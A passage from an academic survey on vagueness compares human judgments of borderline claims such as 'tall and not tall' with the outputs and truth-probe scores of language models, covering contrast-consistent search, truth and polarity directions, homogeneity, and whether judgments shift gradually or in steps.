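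Another possibility is that "near" changes its standard partway through the sentence, so the students never agreed with a real contradiction. Ripley tested this with "The circle both is and isn't near the square", which uses "near" only once. If "near" worked like "you", it could not change within this sentence, just as "Mona sees you, and Louie does too" can't mean that Mona and Louie see different people. Yet students agreed with the shorter sentence just as much. People may still judge each half of the sentence by a different standard while "near" keeps its meaning. Ripley considers this and LP the two best explanations, and says it would be very hard to design an experiment to separate them. Alxatib and Pelletier's weak reading seems to fit his results too, since it makes the sentence completely true of a borderline pair.

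### "Not rich" and "it is not the case that she is rich"

Serchuk and colleagues gave people more ways to answer. They asked 350 students in Calgary to imagine Susan, who is somewhere between women who are clearly rich and women who are clearly not. (For half of the students, the word was "heavy".) The students could call each sentence true, false, neither, both, partially true and partially false, or "true or false, but I don't know which". The table combines the two words, and its third column adds up "neither", "both" and "partially":

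| Sentence | True | False | Neither, both or partially | Don't know which |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susan is rich | 8% | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Susan is not rich | 16% | 15% | 58% | 11% |
| It is not the case that Susan is rich | 36% | 19% | 30% | 16% |
| Either Susan is rich or Susan is not rich | 32% | 39% | 25% | 3% |
| Susan is rich and Susan is not rich | 19% | 56% | 23% | 3% |
| Susan is rich and it is not the case that Susan is rich | 7% | 71% | 14% | 8% |

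Only 12% of students chose the epistemicist's answer (last column) for "Susan is rich". This is some evidence against Bonini and colleagues' hypothesis about how people represent vague words, and weaker evidence against epistemicism itself. "Neither" was the most popular answer, at 30%, followed by "partially true and partially false" at 22%.

Epistemicists and supervaluationists both hold that "Either Susan is rich or Susan is not rich" is true, but more students called it false than true. Keefe, who defends supervaluationism, suggests that people confuse this sentence with "Either Susan is definitely rich or she is definitely not rich", which is false of a borderline case. In the same survey, however, 73% of students called "Susan is definitely rich" false, compared with 20% for "Susan is rich", so they usually noticed the difference. But when Serchuk and colleagues asked other students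 for the boundaries of words such as "tall" and "definitely tall", the answers differed significantly in only two of the five usable comparisons. Keefe's explanation may therefore be right for some sentences, but people don't generally confuse a claim with its "definitely" version.

The wording of the negation also mattered. The philosopher Terence Horgan has proposed that "It is not the case that Susan is rich" is true whenever "Susan is rich" isn't true, even if that sentence is neither true nor false, while "Susan is not rich" is true only if "Susan is rich" is false. More than half of the students answered the two negations differently, and more of them called the longer one true (36% against 16%). But most students didn't call the longer one true, so Horgan's proposal describes a tendency at best.

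Far fewer students accepted the contradiction here than in the line-up experiment (19% against 44.7%). Serchuk and colleagues point out that their students imagined a borderline case, whereas Alxatib and Pelletier's saw one. The answer options probably mattered too. The total rises to 41% if we add the students who called the contradiction neither true nor false, both true and false, or partially true. Some of these students might have ticked "true" on a form that offered only "true", "false" and "can't tell".

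### "Neither" is more acceptable than "both"

"He is neither tall nor not tall" is the negation of "He is tall or not tall". In the strong Kleene tables, LP and fuzzy logic, the "neither" sentence always has the same value as "He is tall and not tall". If people prefer one of the two, the truth tables can't explain why.

In an online experiment, 148 participants read descriptions of someone in the middle range of a population for height, wealth, loudness of voice or another such quality, and answered yes or no to several sentences about that person. They accepted "tall and not tall" more often than plainly false sentences, and accepted "neither tall nor not tall" significantly more often still. Only ten participants accepted an "and" sentence while rejecting the matching "neither" sentence. So the preference for "neither" doesn't come from a split between people who think borderline claims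 are neither true nor false and people who think they are both.

The two readings of "tall" can explain the preference for the "neither" sentence if listeners try the strong reading first. A borderline man is neither strictly tall nor strictly not tall, so the "neither" sentence is true on that reading. No one can be both strictly tall and strictly not tall, so to accept the "and" sentence a listener has to switch to the weak reading of both halves, and some won't. This explanation also predicts that hardly anyone will accept only the "and" sentence. Caution alone would explain the preference for "neither", but not why many people also accept the "and" sentence.

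These results complicate the proposed test, in which a truth probe would score "tall and not tall" at 0 if the model represents a hidden boundary and at 0.5 if it represents fuzzy degrees of truth. A language model learns from writers who may use "tall and not tall" to mean "borderline", so it could represent the phrase as true of a man of 180 cm, and a probe would score it near 1. That score would be good evidence that the model recognises borderline cases, but it would not show whether the model represents "He is tall" as half true, as neither true nor false, or as uncertain. A researcher could look for this effect by comparing "tall and not tall" with "tall and short", which people are less likely to read as describing a borderline case.

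### A probe that assumes negation reverses truth

Some truth probes build in an answer to how a claim is related to its negation. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this through its training objective. It takes pairs of opposite statements, such as "A man of 210 cm is tall" and "A man of 210 cm is not tall". It first subtracts the average activation of each group, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "not". It then adjusts the probe's weights to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible on average:

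loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + (the lower of p⁺ and p⁻)²

Here p⁺ is the probe's score for the statement and p⁻ its score for the negation, both between 0 and 1. The first term is zero only when the two scores add up to 1, and the second only when one of them is 0. Without the second term, a probe could get a loss of zero by scoring everything 0.5.

The table shows the loss for different ways of scoring a claim and its negation:

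| Scores for "tall" and "not tall" | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 (true and false) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (both half true) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 0 (neither is true) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 (both are true) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Training on borderline claims would therefore push the probe away from the scores we expect for a gap, a glut or a half-truth. It would reward the probe equally for scoring the claim that a 180 cm man is tall as definitely true or as definitely false.

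Suppose a model represents "tall" and "not tall" so similarly for this man that the probe has to give both the same score, p. The loss is then (2p − 1)² + p², which is smallest when p is 0.4. The loss would therefore make the two scores add up to 0.8 instead of the expected 1, which a researcher might mistake for evidence of a truth-value gap.

The method can still be used to study vagueness. The loss affects a probe only during training, so a probe trained on settled claims could give a borderline claim and its negation scores of 0.5 each, or 0 each. But a researcher who trains the original version on vague claims cannot use its scores as evidence for bivalence, because the method assumes bivalence.

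### Truth and polarity

Even probes trained with labels often fail on negated statements, as Levinstein and Herrmann found. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer an explanation. They found that models represent simple statements using two directions. Along the general truth direction, G, true statements lie on one side and false ones on the other, whether or not they contain "not". Along the polarity-sensitive direction, P, the two sides swap when a statement is negated. For statements on one topic, this gives roughly:

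activation = m + t·G + t·n·P

Here m is the average activation for the topic, t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and n is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The four kinds of statement therefore lie at:

| Statement | Activation |
|---|---|
| True, affirmative | m + G + P |
| False, affirmative | m − G − P |
| True, negated | m + G − P |
| False, negated | m − G + P |

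A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction G + P, because G and P always occur together in those statements. Suppose G has length 1, P has length 2 and they are at right angles. Measured from m, a true affirmative statement scores 1 + 4 = 5, but a true negated statement scores 1 − 4 = −3 and a false one scores −1 + 4 = 3. The probe therefore ranks false negated statements above true ones, as Poulis and colleagues observed in the early layers of their main model. If P were shorter than G, the ranking would be correct. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements prevents this error, because P cancels out of the averages and leaves G.

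A probe that mixes up truth and polarity can make a borderline claim look like a gap or a glut when it is neither. Suppose the model treats "A man of 181 cm is tall" as slightly truer than not, say with t = 0.2. For "A man of 181 cm is not tall", t is then −0.2. The probe in the example scores the first claim 0.2 × 5 = 1 and the second 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Both scores are positive, which looks like a glut. For a slightly shorter man, with t = −0.2 for the claim that he is tall, both scores are negative, which looks like a gap. The mistake is easier to see in clear cases, because the same probe would also score both "A man of 210 cm is tall" and "A man of 210 cm is not tall" as true.

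As with the toy models, negation alone can't distinguish between the theories, even for a probe that measures only G. The formula also comes from statements that are clearly true or clearly false, so borderline claims may not fit it.

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) used Bürger and colleagues' approach in *Social Priors*. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on documents that gave different accounts of why people use AI chatbots, then applied a truth probe fitted to statements about cities and Spanish translations, together with their negations. Each copy represented the account in its training documents as truer than the alternatives, and the result held when they negated the claims. This is some evidence that such probes work on broad generalisations, which are closer to everyday vague claims than statements about cities are. But Kumar and colleagues compared rival accounts and did not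 test borderline cases.

### When three of five patients improved

The best recent evidence on how models answer questions about truth-value gaps concerns plural sentences. Suppose three of five patients improved after taking a drug. "The patients improved" isn't true, because two of them didn't, and "The patients didn't improve" isn't true either, because three did. Linguists call this homogeneity, since each sentence seems to require all the patients to be alike. In experiments, adults often judge both sentences to be neither completely true nor completely false.

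Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026), in *Neither True nor False*, tested seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 such scenarios. Each scenario stated exactly how many members of a group had some property. The models had to answer "true", "false" or "neither". For a card with five hearts, three of them red, the sentences and results were as follows:

| Sentence | Expected answer | Models' answers |
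|---|---|---|
| The hearts were red | Neither | "Neither" in 40% of cases |
| The hearts weren't red | Neither | "Neither" in 8% of cases, "false" in 84% |
| All the hearts were red | False | At least 96% correct for every model |
| Not all the hearts were red | True | At least 99% correct for every model |

On average, the models answered "neither" to both of the first two sentences in only 5% of scenarios, and the best model, Gemma-2-9B, did so in 15%. The models' near-perfect answers about "all" and "not all" show that they could tell how many hearts were red.

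When Nakshbandi and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, 92% of their explanations for calling the first sentence false restated it using a word such as "all". For the negated sentence, 48% restated it as a claim about none of the group. The models therefore seem to identify a condition that would make each sentence true, and to answer "false" whenever that condition isn't met. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the instructions contained the words "all", "some" and "none", and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

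Explaining the rule to the models didn't reliably help. When the instructions stated that such sentences are neither true nor false of mixed groups, Yi-1.5-9B answered "neither" to both sentences in 56% of scenarios, up from 1%, but Llama-3.1-8B called both false in 99%, up from 54%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average rate of answering "neither" to both sentences to 1%, and asking the models to list every member of the group raised it to 14%.

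This study measured the models' answers and not their activations, so a model could represent these gaps internally and still answer "false". The models are also small and mostly from 2024, and much more capable ones may do better. Still, the results are a reason for caution in using a model's answers to label borderline claims. In the line-up experiment, students had no "neither" option, so some of them may have used "false" to mean "not true". The language models seem to have done the same even though they could answer "neither".

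Plural gaps also differ from vagueness because it is clear exactly which three of the five hearts are red. A model can also avoid the gap by reading the two sentences as "All the hearts were red" and "None of the hearts were red", which are both simply false. "Tall" and "not tall" have no equally obvious rewording, although a model that reads "not tall" as "short" could also call both false of a man of average height. We therefore can't infer from the 84% figure how often models would call "A man of 180 cm is not tall" false.

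### Circular claims that only look contradictory

Models can also mistake an unsettled claim for a contradiction. Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, studied sets of statements about each other, such as these:

- A says that B is true.
- B says that C is false.
- C says that A is false and B is true.

We can't settle these statements by starting with one and following the references, because each depends on another that is still unsettled. If we give all three the middle value of the strong Kleene tables, recalculating never changes it. But of the eight combinations of true and false, exactly one works, in which A and B are true and C is false.

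Bae gave 56 such puzzles, each with exactly one solution, to four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The models could answer "true", "false", "underdetermined" or "inconsistent". On average, they called the circular puzzles inconsistent 31 percentage points more often than matching puzzles that had the same solution but no circle, because fixed truth values replaced some of the references. The difference was about the same when the puzzles described switches that were on or off, so the word "true" didn't cause it. When Bae rewrote the puzzles as ordinary logical constraints with the same solution, the models called them inconsistent 36 percentage points less often than the circular versions.

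Each of these puzzles has only one solution, so none is underdetermined. The models also made this mistake on a larger set of 108 circular puzzles, a third of which were underdetermined because the statement in question could consistently be either true or false. They called 43% of this set inconsistent, compared with 16% of the matching puzzles without circles. None of the statements are vague, so a model might not make the same mistake about a borderline claim. If it did, it might call the claim "contradictory" only because it couldn't settle whether the claim was true.

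Bae also applied truth directions fitted to simple sums to the models' activations. For puzzles without circles, these directions separated true answers from false ones moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.85. They did no better than guessing on circular puzzles (0.44 to 0.51) and little better on the versions written as constraints (0.52 to 0.60). Yet the models' most common mistake on the constraint versions was answering "underdetermined" rather than "inconsistent". So when a truth probe finds no definite answer, we can't tell from it whether the model will treat the claim as contradictory or merely open.

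## Whether judgments and scores change gradually or in steps

Researchers need judgments on a whole series of cases, not just one borderline case, to tell whether "tall" gives way to "not tall" gradually or all at once. People's judgments usually form a smooth S-shaped curve, while the scores of some early truth probes jumped from one extreme to the other. Both results need careful interpretation, because averaging can make sharp judgments look gradual, and training on true/false labels can turn gradual differences into jumps.

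### The S-shaped curve in human judgments

In 1978 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked people whether 482 items belonged to one of 17 categories. They also collected ratings of how typical each item was. *Typicality, Graded Membership and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) plots the share of "yes" answers against typicality. The share stays near zero for the least typical items, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near 100%. This is close to the curve produced by a threshold that varies according to a normal distribution.

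Hampton gives the same explanation. Every item resembles the category to some degree, and people say an item belongs if its resemblance passes a threshold whose position varies. Robins and penguins are both well above the threshold for "bird", so nearly everyone calls them birds, although robins are more typical. Similarly, everyone would agree that two piano notes near the top of the keyboard are both high and that one is higher than the other.

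We should therefore expect judgments of truth to level off while typicality keeps rising. Men of 200 and 220 cm are both plainly tall. If a truth probe gives the second man a much higher raw score, the score may reflect height or typicality rather than truth.

A bell-curve threshold has the odd consequence that nothing ever belongs to a category completely. It would make a mountain a piece of furniture to some tiny degree. Hampton prefers a curve that actually reaches 0 and 1. If the borderline region for "tall" runs from 170 to 190 cm, his formula gives:

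degree = 2 × ((h − 170) / 20)² from 170 to 180 cm

degree = 1 − 2 × ((190 − h) / 20)² from 180 to 190 cm

A man of 175 cm is then tall to degree 0.125, a man of 180 cm to degree 0.5 and a man of 185 cm to degree 0.875. The curve flattens near 170 and 190 cm, so it has no visible corners. But the degree still first reaches 1 at exactly 190 cm. Hampton replies that the limits of the region are as vague as the threshold itself, which is the usual answer to higher-order vagueness.

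### Sharp judgments behind smooth averages

The share of people who say yes is not a degree of membership. In Hampton's example, if 60% of people say that chess is a sport, everyone may be unsure and lean slightly towards yes, or 60% may be certain that it is a sport and 40% certain that it isn't.

Suppose ten people each have an exact cut-off for "tall", one at each centimetre from 175 to 184 cm. None of them calls a man of 174 cm tall, half call a man of 179 cm tall, and all call a man of 184 cm tall. Over this range, the share who say "tall" rises by ten percentage points with each centimetre, although each person's judgment changes from "no" to "yes" in one step.

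Testing the same people twice helps to separate the two possibilities. When McCloskey and Glucksberg repeated their questions a few weeks later, people changed their answers most often on borderline items, but they disagreed with their own earlier answers less than they disagreed with each other. The smooth curve therefore seems to come from both lasting differences between people and wavering by each person.

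A model with sharp thresholds can also represent wavering. In *Comparing the Threshold and Prototype Model for Gradable Adjectives*, Johnson, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2024) asked 98 English speakers to judge men's heights, people's ages, cycling speeds and summer temperatures in London. In one task, participants moved a slider between two words, such as "young" and "old". In another, they marked sentences such as "A person whose age is 66 years is old" as true or false. They also stated where each word starts to apply.

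The researchers then simulated a curve from these stated thresholds. For each age, a computer picked a threshold at random, scored the age 1 if it was at or above the threshold and 0 if it was below, and averaged 10,000 such scores. If a participant's "young" ended at 40 and "old" began at 65, the computer picked thresholds from 40 to 65, so that participant's simulated score for "old" would climb from 0 at 40 to about 0.4 at 50 and 1 at 65.

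The simulated curves were close to the observed ones, both for the whole group and for most individuals. A rival simulation, which compared each case with typical examples of both words, did almost as well. So even one person's smooth slider ratings don't show that the person thinks truth comes in degrees. However, Johnson and colleagues compared the group simulations with logistic curves fitted to the answers. Such curves are S-shaped whatever the answers look like, so this comparison could miss small steps.

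### Huang's stark changes

One experiment appears to show steps. In *Manifestation of Vagueness in Language Use*, Huang (2012) tested whether people follow the principle behind the sorites paradox, that a tiny difference never matters. Forty native English speakers at Cambridge saw sets of seven pictures, such as leaves ranging from green to yellow, and ticked the ones that fitted a vague description, such as "withered". Each set had three clear examples, a borderline case and three clear non-examples.

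Half of the participants saw sets with large differences between neighbouring pictures (10 units of colour or shape), and the other half saw sets with small differences (5 units). The table shows how often they ticked each picture, averaged over six descriptions:

| Picture | Large differences | Small differences |
|---|---|---|
| Clearest example | 93% | 95% |
| Second clear example | 91% | 88% |
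| Third clear example | 76% | 61% |
| Borderline case | 29% | 38% |
| Clear non-examples | below 7% | below 7% |

Huang points out that the share of ticks drops sharply around the borderline case and that smaller differences didn't make the answers more uniform. With small differences, people began to drop out earlier, at the third clear example. Huang concludes that people don't use vague words the way the sorites argument requires.

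That conclusion is reasonable, since hardly anyone kept ticking to the end of the series. But the figures also fit a gradual change. Between the third clear example and the borderline case, the share fell by 47 percentage points over 10 units in one version and by 23 points over 5 units in the other, or about 4.7 points per unit in both. The drop looks stark partly because the pictures were far apart. The third example also received fewer ticks in the version with small differences, where it was only half as far from the borderline case.

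Each participant's answers had to contain a jump, because participants could only tick a picture or leave it. Participants stopped ticking at different points. With small differences between pictures, roughly a quarter stopped after the second clear example, a quarter after the third, and one in three after the borderline case. Huang expects smaller differences to spread the stopping points further and make the group's curve even smoother.

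### Truth ratings and probes in 2021

*Human-Model Divergence in the Handling of Vagueness* (Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and Van Durme, 2021) is the closest forerunner of a truth probe on a sorites series. It compared people's graded judgments with models' outputs, first for pictures and then for written definitions.

The picture study used LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images. The researchers collected yes/no questions containing "sunny", "cloudy", "new", "old", "adult" or "young", and asked ten people to answer each one on a slider from "no" to "yes". In one dataset, LXMERT's accuracy on "sunny" was 99.67% when all the original annotators had agreed and 69.78% when at least one had disagreed. About half of the pictures were borderline by this standard.

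When the researchers arranged the pictures by average rating, people's answers formed an S-shaped curve, while LXMERT's stayed close to 0 or 1. The model could have answered "partly cloudy" or "overcast", but it put more than 98% of its probability on "yes" and "no" and rarely divided it evenly between them.

The ratings from different people were fairly close together even in the middle of the range. Individuals put the slider in the middle, so the smooth curve for pictures wasn't just an average of people who chose "yes" and people who chose "no". The researchers had excluded annotators who often disagreed with the majority, which would reduce the spread somewhat, but the remaining annotators still gave middle ratings that LXMERT rarely produced.

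The second study is closer to truth probing. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues wanted statements that a text-only model could judge without knowing about a particular scene, so they paired each of 2,542 common English nouns with its own dictionary definition to make a true sentence, and with the definition of a related word to make a false one. For example, "T-shirt is a close-fitting pullover shirt" is true, and "a teammate is someone who is under suspicion" is false.

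They trained probes on 4,000 of these sentences, using activations from BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, three language models from 2018 and 2019. The probes were small neural networks rather than linear probes, and came in three designs. One used the average activation over the whole sentence, another the activation at a special token that represents the sentence, and the third compared the word with its definition. All three did clearly better than chance, while probes trained on randomly assigned labels did not. This suggests that the language models' activations contained some information about which definitions were right.

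Crowdworkers then rated 96 of the sentences on a slider from false to true, with ten ratings per sentence, and could also tick "I don't know". Most sentences ended up near one end of the scale, but some fell in between, including "a separation is the state of lacking unity" and "a baby is a person's brother or sister". The probes again put nearly every sentence at one extreme or the other.

To measure the difference, the researchers arranged the sentences by their average human rating and fitted a sigmoid curve, with an adjustable midpoint and steepness, to each set of scores. The typical distance between the curve and the human ratings was 0.051, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.326 for random numbers and about the same or larger for the probes.

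These figures exaggerate the contrast because the human ratings determined the order of the sentences. Those ratings were bound to rise smoothly from left to right, while the probes' scores weren't. The fit also doesn't measure how sudden the change from false to true was. A jump from 0 to 1 is a very steep S-shaped curve, so a probe that scored the first half of the sentences 0 and the second half 1 would have fitted well without giving any middling scores. The poor fit shows that the probes often put sentences at the wrong extreme, which agrees with their lower accuracy.

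It is also unclear how many of the sentences rated near the middle were vague. People might have put the slider there because a definition was partly right, because the word was abstract, or because they weren't sure what it meant. For some of the sentences with the widest spread of ratings, a single annotator gave an extreme answer. The study is better evidence that people use the middle of a truth scale than that they use it because of vagueness.

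### Why true/false labels push scores to the extremes

The extreme scores may have come from training and not from how the language models represented the sentences. Probes of this kind usually learn by minimising cross-entropy. If p is the probability that a probe assigns to "true", its loss on one sentence is:

- −log p, if the label is "true"
- −log(1 − p), if the label is "false"

Greater confidence always reduces a probe's loss on a sentence it classifies correctly. For a true sentence, the loss is 0.105 at p = 0.9, 0.010 at p = 0.99 and 0.001 at p = 0.999.

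Mixed labels would keep the probe's scores for borderline sentences from being pushed toward 0 or 1. Suppose the training data contains many nearly identical borderline sentences, and 60% of them are labeled "true". The average loss is then lowest at a score of 0.6, where it is 0.673, compared with 1.848 at a score of 0.99. But each sentence in the dictionary data had only one label, which depended on how the researchers had built the sentence. Even if people would have rated a sentence 0.6, the probe learned to score it as close as possible to 0 or 1, and its two layers of adjustable weights made it flexible enough to do so.

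Stengel-Eskin and colleagues note that Zhongyang Li and colleagues had found the same problem in 2019, when they trained models to judge which of two events was more plausible. Li and colleagues got better results when they rewarded the model for ranking the plausible event higher by a set margin and gave no extra reward for confidence beyond that margin.

Researchers could get middling scores for borderline cases of "tall" by training a probe on people's slider ratings, but a smooth curve would then be unsurprising. A graded pattern is more informative if the probe was trained only on clear cases, because the pattern could not have come from graded labels.

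### Graded plausibility inside language models

Lepori, Hu and colleagues found a graded pattern of this kind in their work on plausible and implausible events. They grouped events into four categories:

- Probable: chilling a drink using ice
- Improbable: chilling a drink using snow
- Impossible: chilling a drink using fire
- Inconceivable: chilling a drink using yesterday

For each pair of categories, Lepori and colleagues subtracted the activations for matching sentences and averaged the differences to get a direction, for example from impossible to probable events. They used only category labels to build these directions, and the labels don't indicate whether one improbable event is closer to impossible than another.

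They then measured where new sentences fell along three of these directions, and used the three numbers to predict how a group of people would divide when sorting the events into categories. They fitted only this last step, a logistic regression, to the proportions of people who chose each answer, and tested it each time on a sentence they had left out. It predicted people's answers better than the probability that the language model gave to the sentence. Sentences that fell between two categories tended to divide people most.

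The table shows some predictions from Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model. The first two columns give the predicted share of people who would call the event possible, and the last gives the actual share:

| Event | From the directions | From the sentence's probability | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a car | 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Cleaning a road | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Cleaning a cloud | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
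| Staying awake for 5 hours | 0.94 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Staying awake for 5 days | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Staying awake for 5 years | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The last three rows are a very short series in which only the length of time changes. The sentence's probability hardly varies, but its position along the directions changes in the same order as people's answers. So linear directions built from categories can preserve graded differences between cases. The extreme scores in the 2021 study therefore don't necessarily mean that a language model's activations lack such differences, although the models in the two studies are very different. In Lepori and colleagues' tests, models with fewer than two billion parameters did much worse on new kinds of sentence.

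The direction between probable and improbable events matched people's ratings of how likely an event was, but this doesn't show that these models represent degrees of truth. Chilling a drink using snow is unlikely, but "Anna chilled her drink using snow" is completely true if she did it. It is also not unlikely for a man to be 180 cm, even though it is unclear whether a man of that height is tall.

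The disagreement about staying awake for five days may not involve vagueness either. People have stayed awake longer, so the 47% who called it impossible may have been wrong about sleep. A direction that predicts disagreement could respond to hard factual questions as well as to borderline cases. To connect the method to truth, researchers would need to test whether scores along a truth direction predict how many people call a man of each height tall, and whether a plausibility direction does so equally well.

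Gradation can also come from the experimenter's choices. In *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, Cho (2026) studied how strongly a weaker word suggests that a stronger one doesn't apply. "Some" usually suggests "not all", while "warm" rarely suggests "not hot". Cho pushed the activations of four open models towards readings like "not all". The differences between words mostly disappeared when every word got the same push, but the results varied between words when Cho set each push according to a grade assigned to the word in advance. Cho concludes that the models represent these differences by degrees, but some of the gradation came from the pushes.

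### Steps that come from the way we write numbers

A sudden step in a model's activations may be unrelated to a vague word. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* tested six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed", using every number from 4 to 20, and compared the activations for each pair of numbers.

If a model represents size smoothly, the distance between two activations should depend only on how far apart the numbers are on a logarithmic scale. In all six models, this rule fitted the distances better when it added a fixed amount for pairs that crossed from one digit to two. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as an average step. There was no such jump around 15, where the number of digits stays the same. The effect was about 4 to 13 times larger between 99 and 100, and very small around 150.

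A change in written form is apparently enough to produce the jump between "9" and "10", even when the number of tokens stays the same. The Llama models in the experiment represent each of these numbers as a single token, and their activations still showed the jump. Most of the models couldn't reliably classify numbers as having one digit or two, so a jump in activations doesn't require a category that the model can identify. The jump can still affect answers. Five of the six models were more confident about which of two numbers was larger when the numbers had different numbers of digits.

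The experiment also covered a vague distinction, between hot and cold. Models' representations of temperatures from −20 to 100°C showed no jump near 22°C, where "cold" changes to "hot". This is some evidence that models represent the temperatures themselves without a sharp boundary, but a model might represent 21 and 23°C almost identically and still separate the claims "21°C is hot" and "23°C is hot". The series also included negative numbers and the change from one digit to two, which could have hidden a small jump at 22°C.

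The hazard is greatest when the number of digits changes inside the borderline region. For example, with the revised wording, the students in Serchuk and colleagues' survey gave average boundaries of about 99 and 107 minutes for a "long" film. A probe's score could therefore jump between "A film of 99 minutes is long" and "A film of 100 minutes is long" because of the extra digit, just where we would look for a boundary. Writing the lengths as "1 hour 39 minutes" and "1 hour 40 minutes" would avoid the extra digit. Ages are safer because the number of digits changes only between 9 and 10, when people are clearly young, and between 99 and 100, when they are clearly old.

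### Degree words and quantifiers

Models' written answers can also change in steps where we would expect gradual change. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, instructions such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation". The model had to answer with a percentage. Tabach tried each of ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically", 30 times.

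The ten words produced only five different median answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%, while "dramatically" and "drastically" both gave 70%. "Moderately" gave 45%, less than "slightly". The model therefore distinguished weak words from strong ones but not smaller differences in strength.

The result also depended on the starting figure. When the instruction said that innovation already took up 75% of the time, the model raised the figure to 80% for all ten words. At 89%, it made small increases for the weak words but refused to change anything for "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly". For "drastically", it usually raised the figure to about 91%, so a small difference in wording could determine whether the model made any change.

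These steps may be weak evidence of what the words mean to the model. Tabach didn't test the instruction without a degree word, so 50% may be the model's default answer to any request for more. Tabach also didn't compare the model with people, who might merge some of the same words.

In *Are LLMs Models of Distributional Semantics?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked people and models questions about quantifiers, such as "There are 500 balls. 234 of them are yellow. Are many balls yellow?" They varied the numbers and asked about "few", "more than half" and "less than half" as well. They defined the threshold for "many" as the lowest proportion at which most people said yes, and measured the models' thresholds in a similar way.

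People's thresholds stayed about the same whether there were ten objects or a thousand. For many of the models, the thresholds for the vague words fell as the total rose, while those for the exact phrases mostly didn't. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may treat "many" partly as a fixed count. Under that rule, 200 yellow balls might count as "many" whether there are 300 balls or 1,000.

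The researchers conclude that models agree with people better on exact quantifiers than on vague ones. This conclusion is less secure, because on average the open models they tested were closer to people on "many" than on "more than half". The experiment also can't show whether a model's judgments change gradually or suddenly. The researchers reduced each set of answers to the proportion at which "yes" overtakes "no", which can be the same in both cases.

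### "Slightly tall"

In *MASP*, Gao, Ding and Liu measured how judgments change across a range of values. They told 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini-2.0-Flash, that a 120 cm plant is tall and an 80 cm plant is short, then asked whether it followed that plants of other heights, from 60 to 140 cm, were "tall", "very tall", "slightly tall" and so on. They also asked 120 people similar questions in English or Chinese.

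For people and most models, a plant had to be taller to count as "very tall" or "extremely tall" than as "tall". But people's agreement with weaker phrases such as "relatively tall" rose with height up to around 110 cm and then fell, whereas the models' agreement kept rising.

Gao and colleagues treat this as a failure to understand the weakening words. But the models' answers make sense if "slightly tall" means "at least slightly tall", which is also true of a very tall plant. People seem to take it to mean "slightly tall, but no more than that". This limits how researchers could use such phrases to study vagueness, because a weakening word that can pick out the middle of a series for people may not do so for a model.

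The study compares human and model curves by their correlation, which was 0.87 for GPT-4o and 0.96 for Gemini-2.0-Flash on plain English adjectives such as "tall". These correlations provide little evidence about whether a model's answers change gradually or in steps. If people's answers rose in a straight line, a model that jumped from "no" to "yes" at the midpoint would still have a correlation of about 0.87 with them.

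### Ordering cases without placing them

Models can also rank cases correctly without placing each one correctly on a scale. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, asked seven models about eight political parties in Japan and South Korea. Their answer key came from researchers who had measured how much of each party's manifesto dealt with each issue. The models had to pick which of four parties emphasized an issue most, and to rate how much a single party emphasized it on a four-level scale.

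| Task | Models correct | Best fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Choose one party's level of emphasis | 22.4% | 37.9% |

The last column shows the score for giving the same answer every time. On the second task, the models would have done better by always choosing the lowest level. They usually placed parties too high. They called an issue a moderate or core priority in 72.2% of cases, when this was correct in only 33.7%. But because the errors were in the same direction, the parties often stayed in the right order. When Attia and Chudziak ranked the parties by the levels the models had given them, the ranking was about as accurate as the models' direct comparisons.

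This is probably because people often write that one party cares more about welfare than another, and rarely state what percentage of a manifesto covers it. Similarly, writers may often say that one man is taller than another but seldom discuss how tall someone must be to count as tall. However, the party study concerns missing facts rather than vagueness, since the models chose correctly 95.6% of the time when the researchers put the true levels in the prompt.

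A truth probe might have a similar weakness. If its scores for "A man of h cm is tall" rise steadily from 170 to 190 cm, it orders the claims sensibly, but it may still place them wrongly on the scale from "plainly false" to "plainly true". Attia and Chudziak could check the models' placements against coded manifestos. For "tall", the nearest equivalent is a set of human judgments at each height.

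## Whether the boundary moves with context

The theories so far mostly treat the boundary of "tall", or the borderline region around it, as fixed while we work along a sorites series. Contextualists think it moves depending on whom we are comparing a person with, why we care about their height, and which verdicts we have already given. Variable-threshold models also let the cut-off differ between occasions, but contextualists add that looking for the boundary is one thing that shifts it.

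### A boundary that is never where we look

Graff (2000), who later wrote as Delia Graff Fara, holds the version of epistemicism in which the boundary moves. She begins *Shifting Sands* by objecting that supervaluationists and other epistemicists hold that the general sorites premise is false but don't explain why we believed it. Even if there is a cut-off for "tall", whichever point in the series we consider, we feel sure that the cut-off isn't there.

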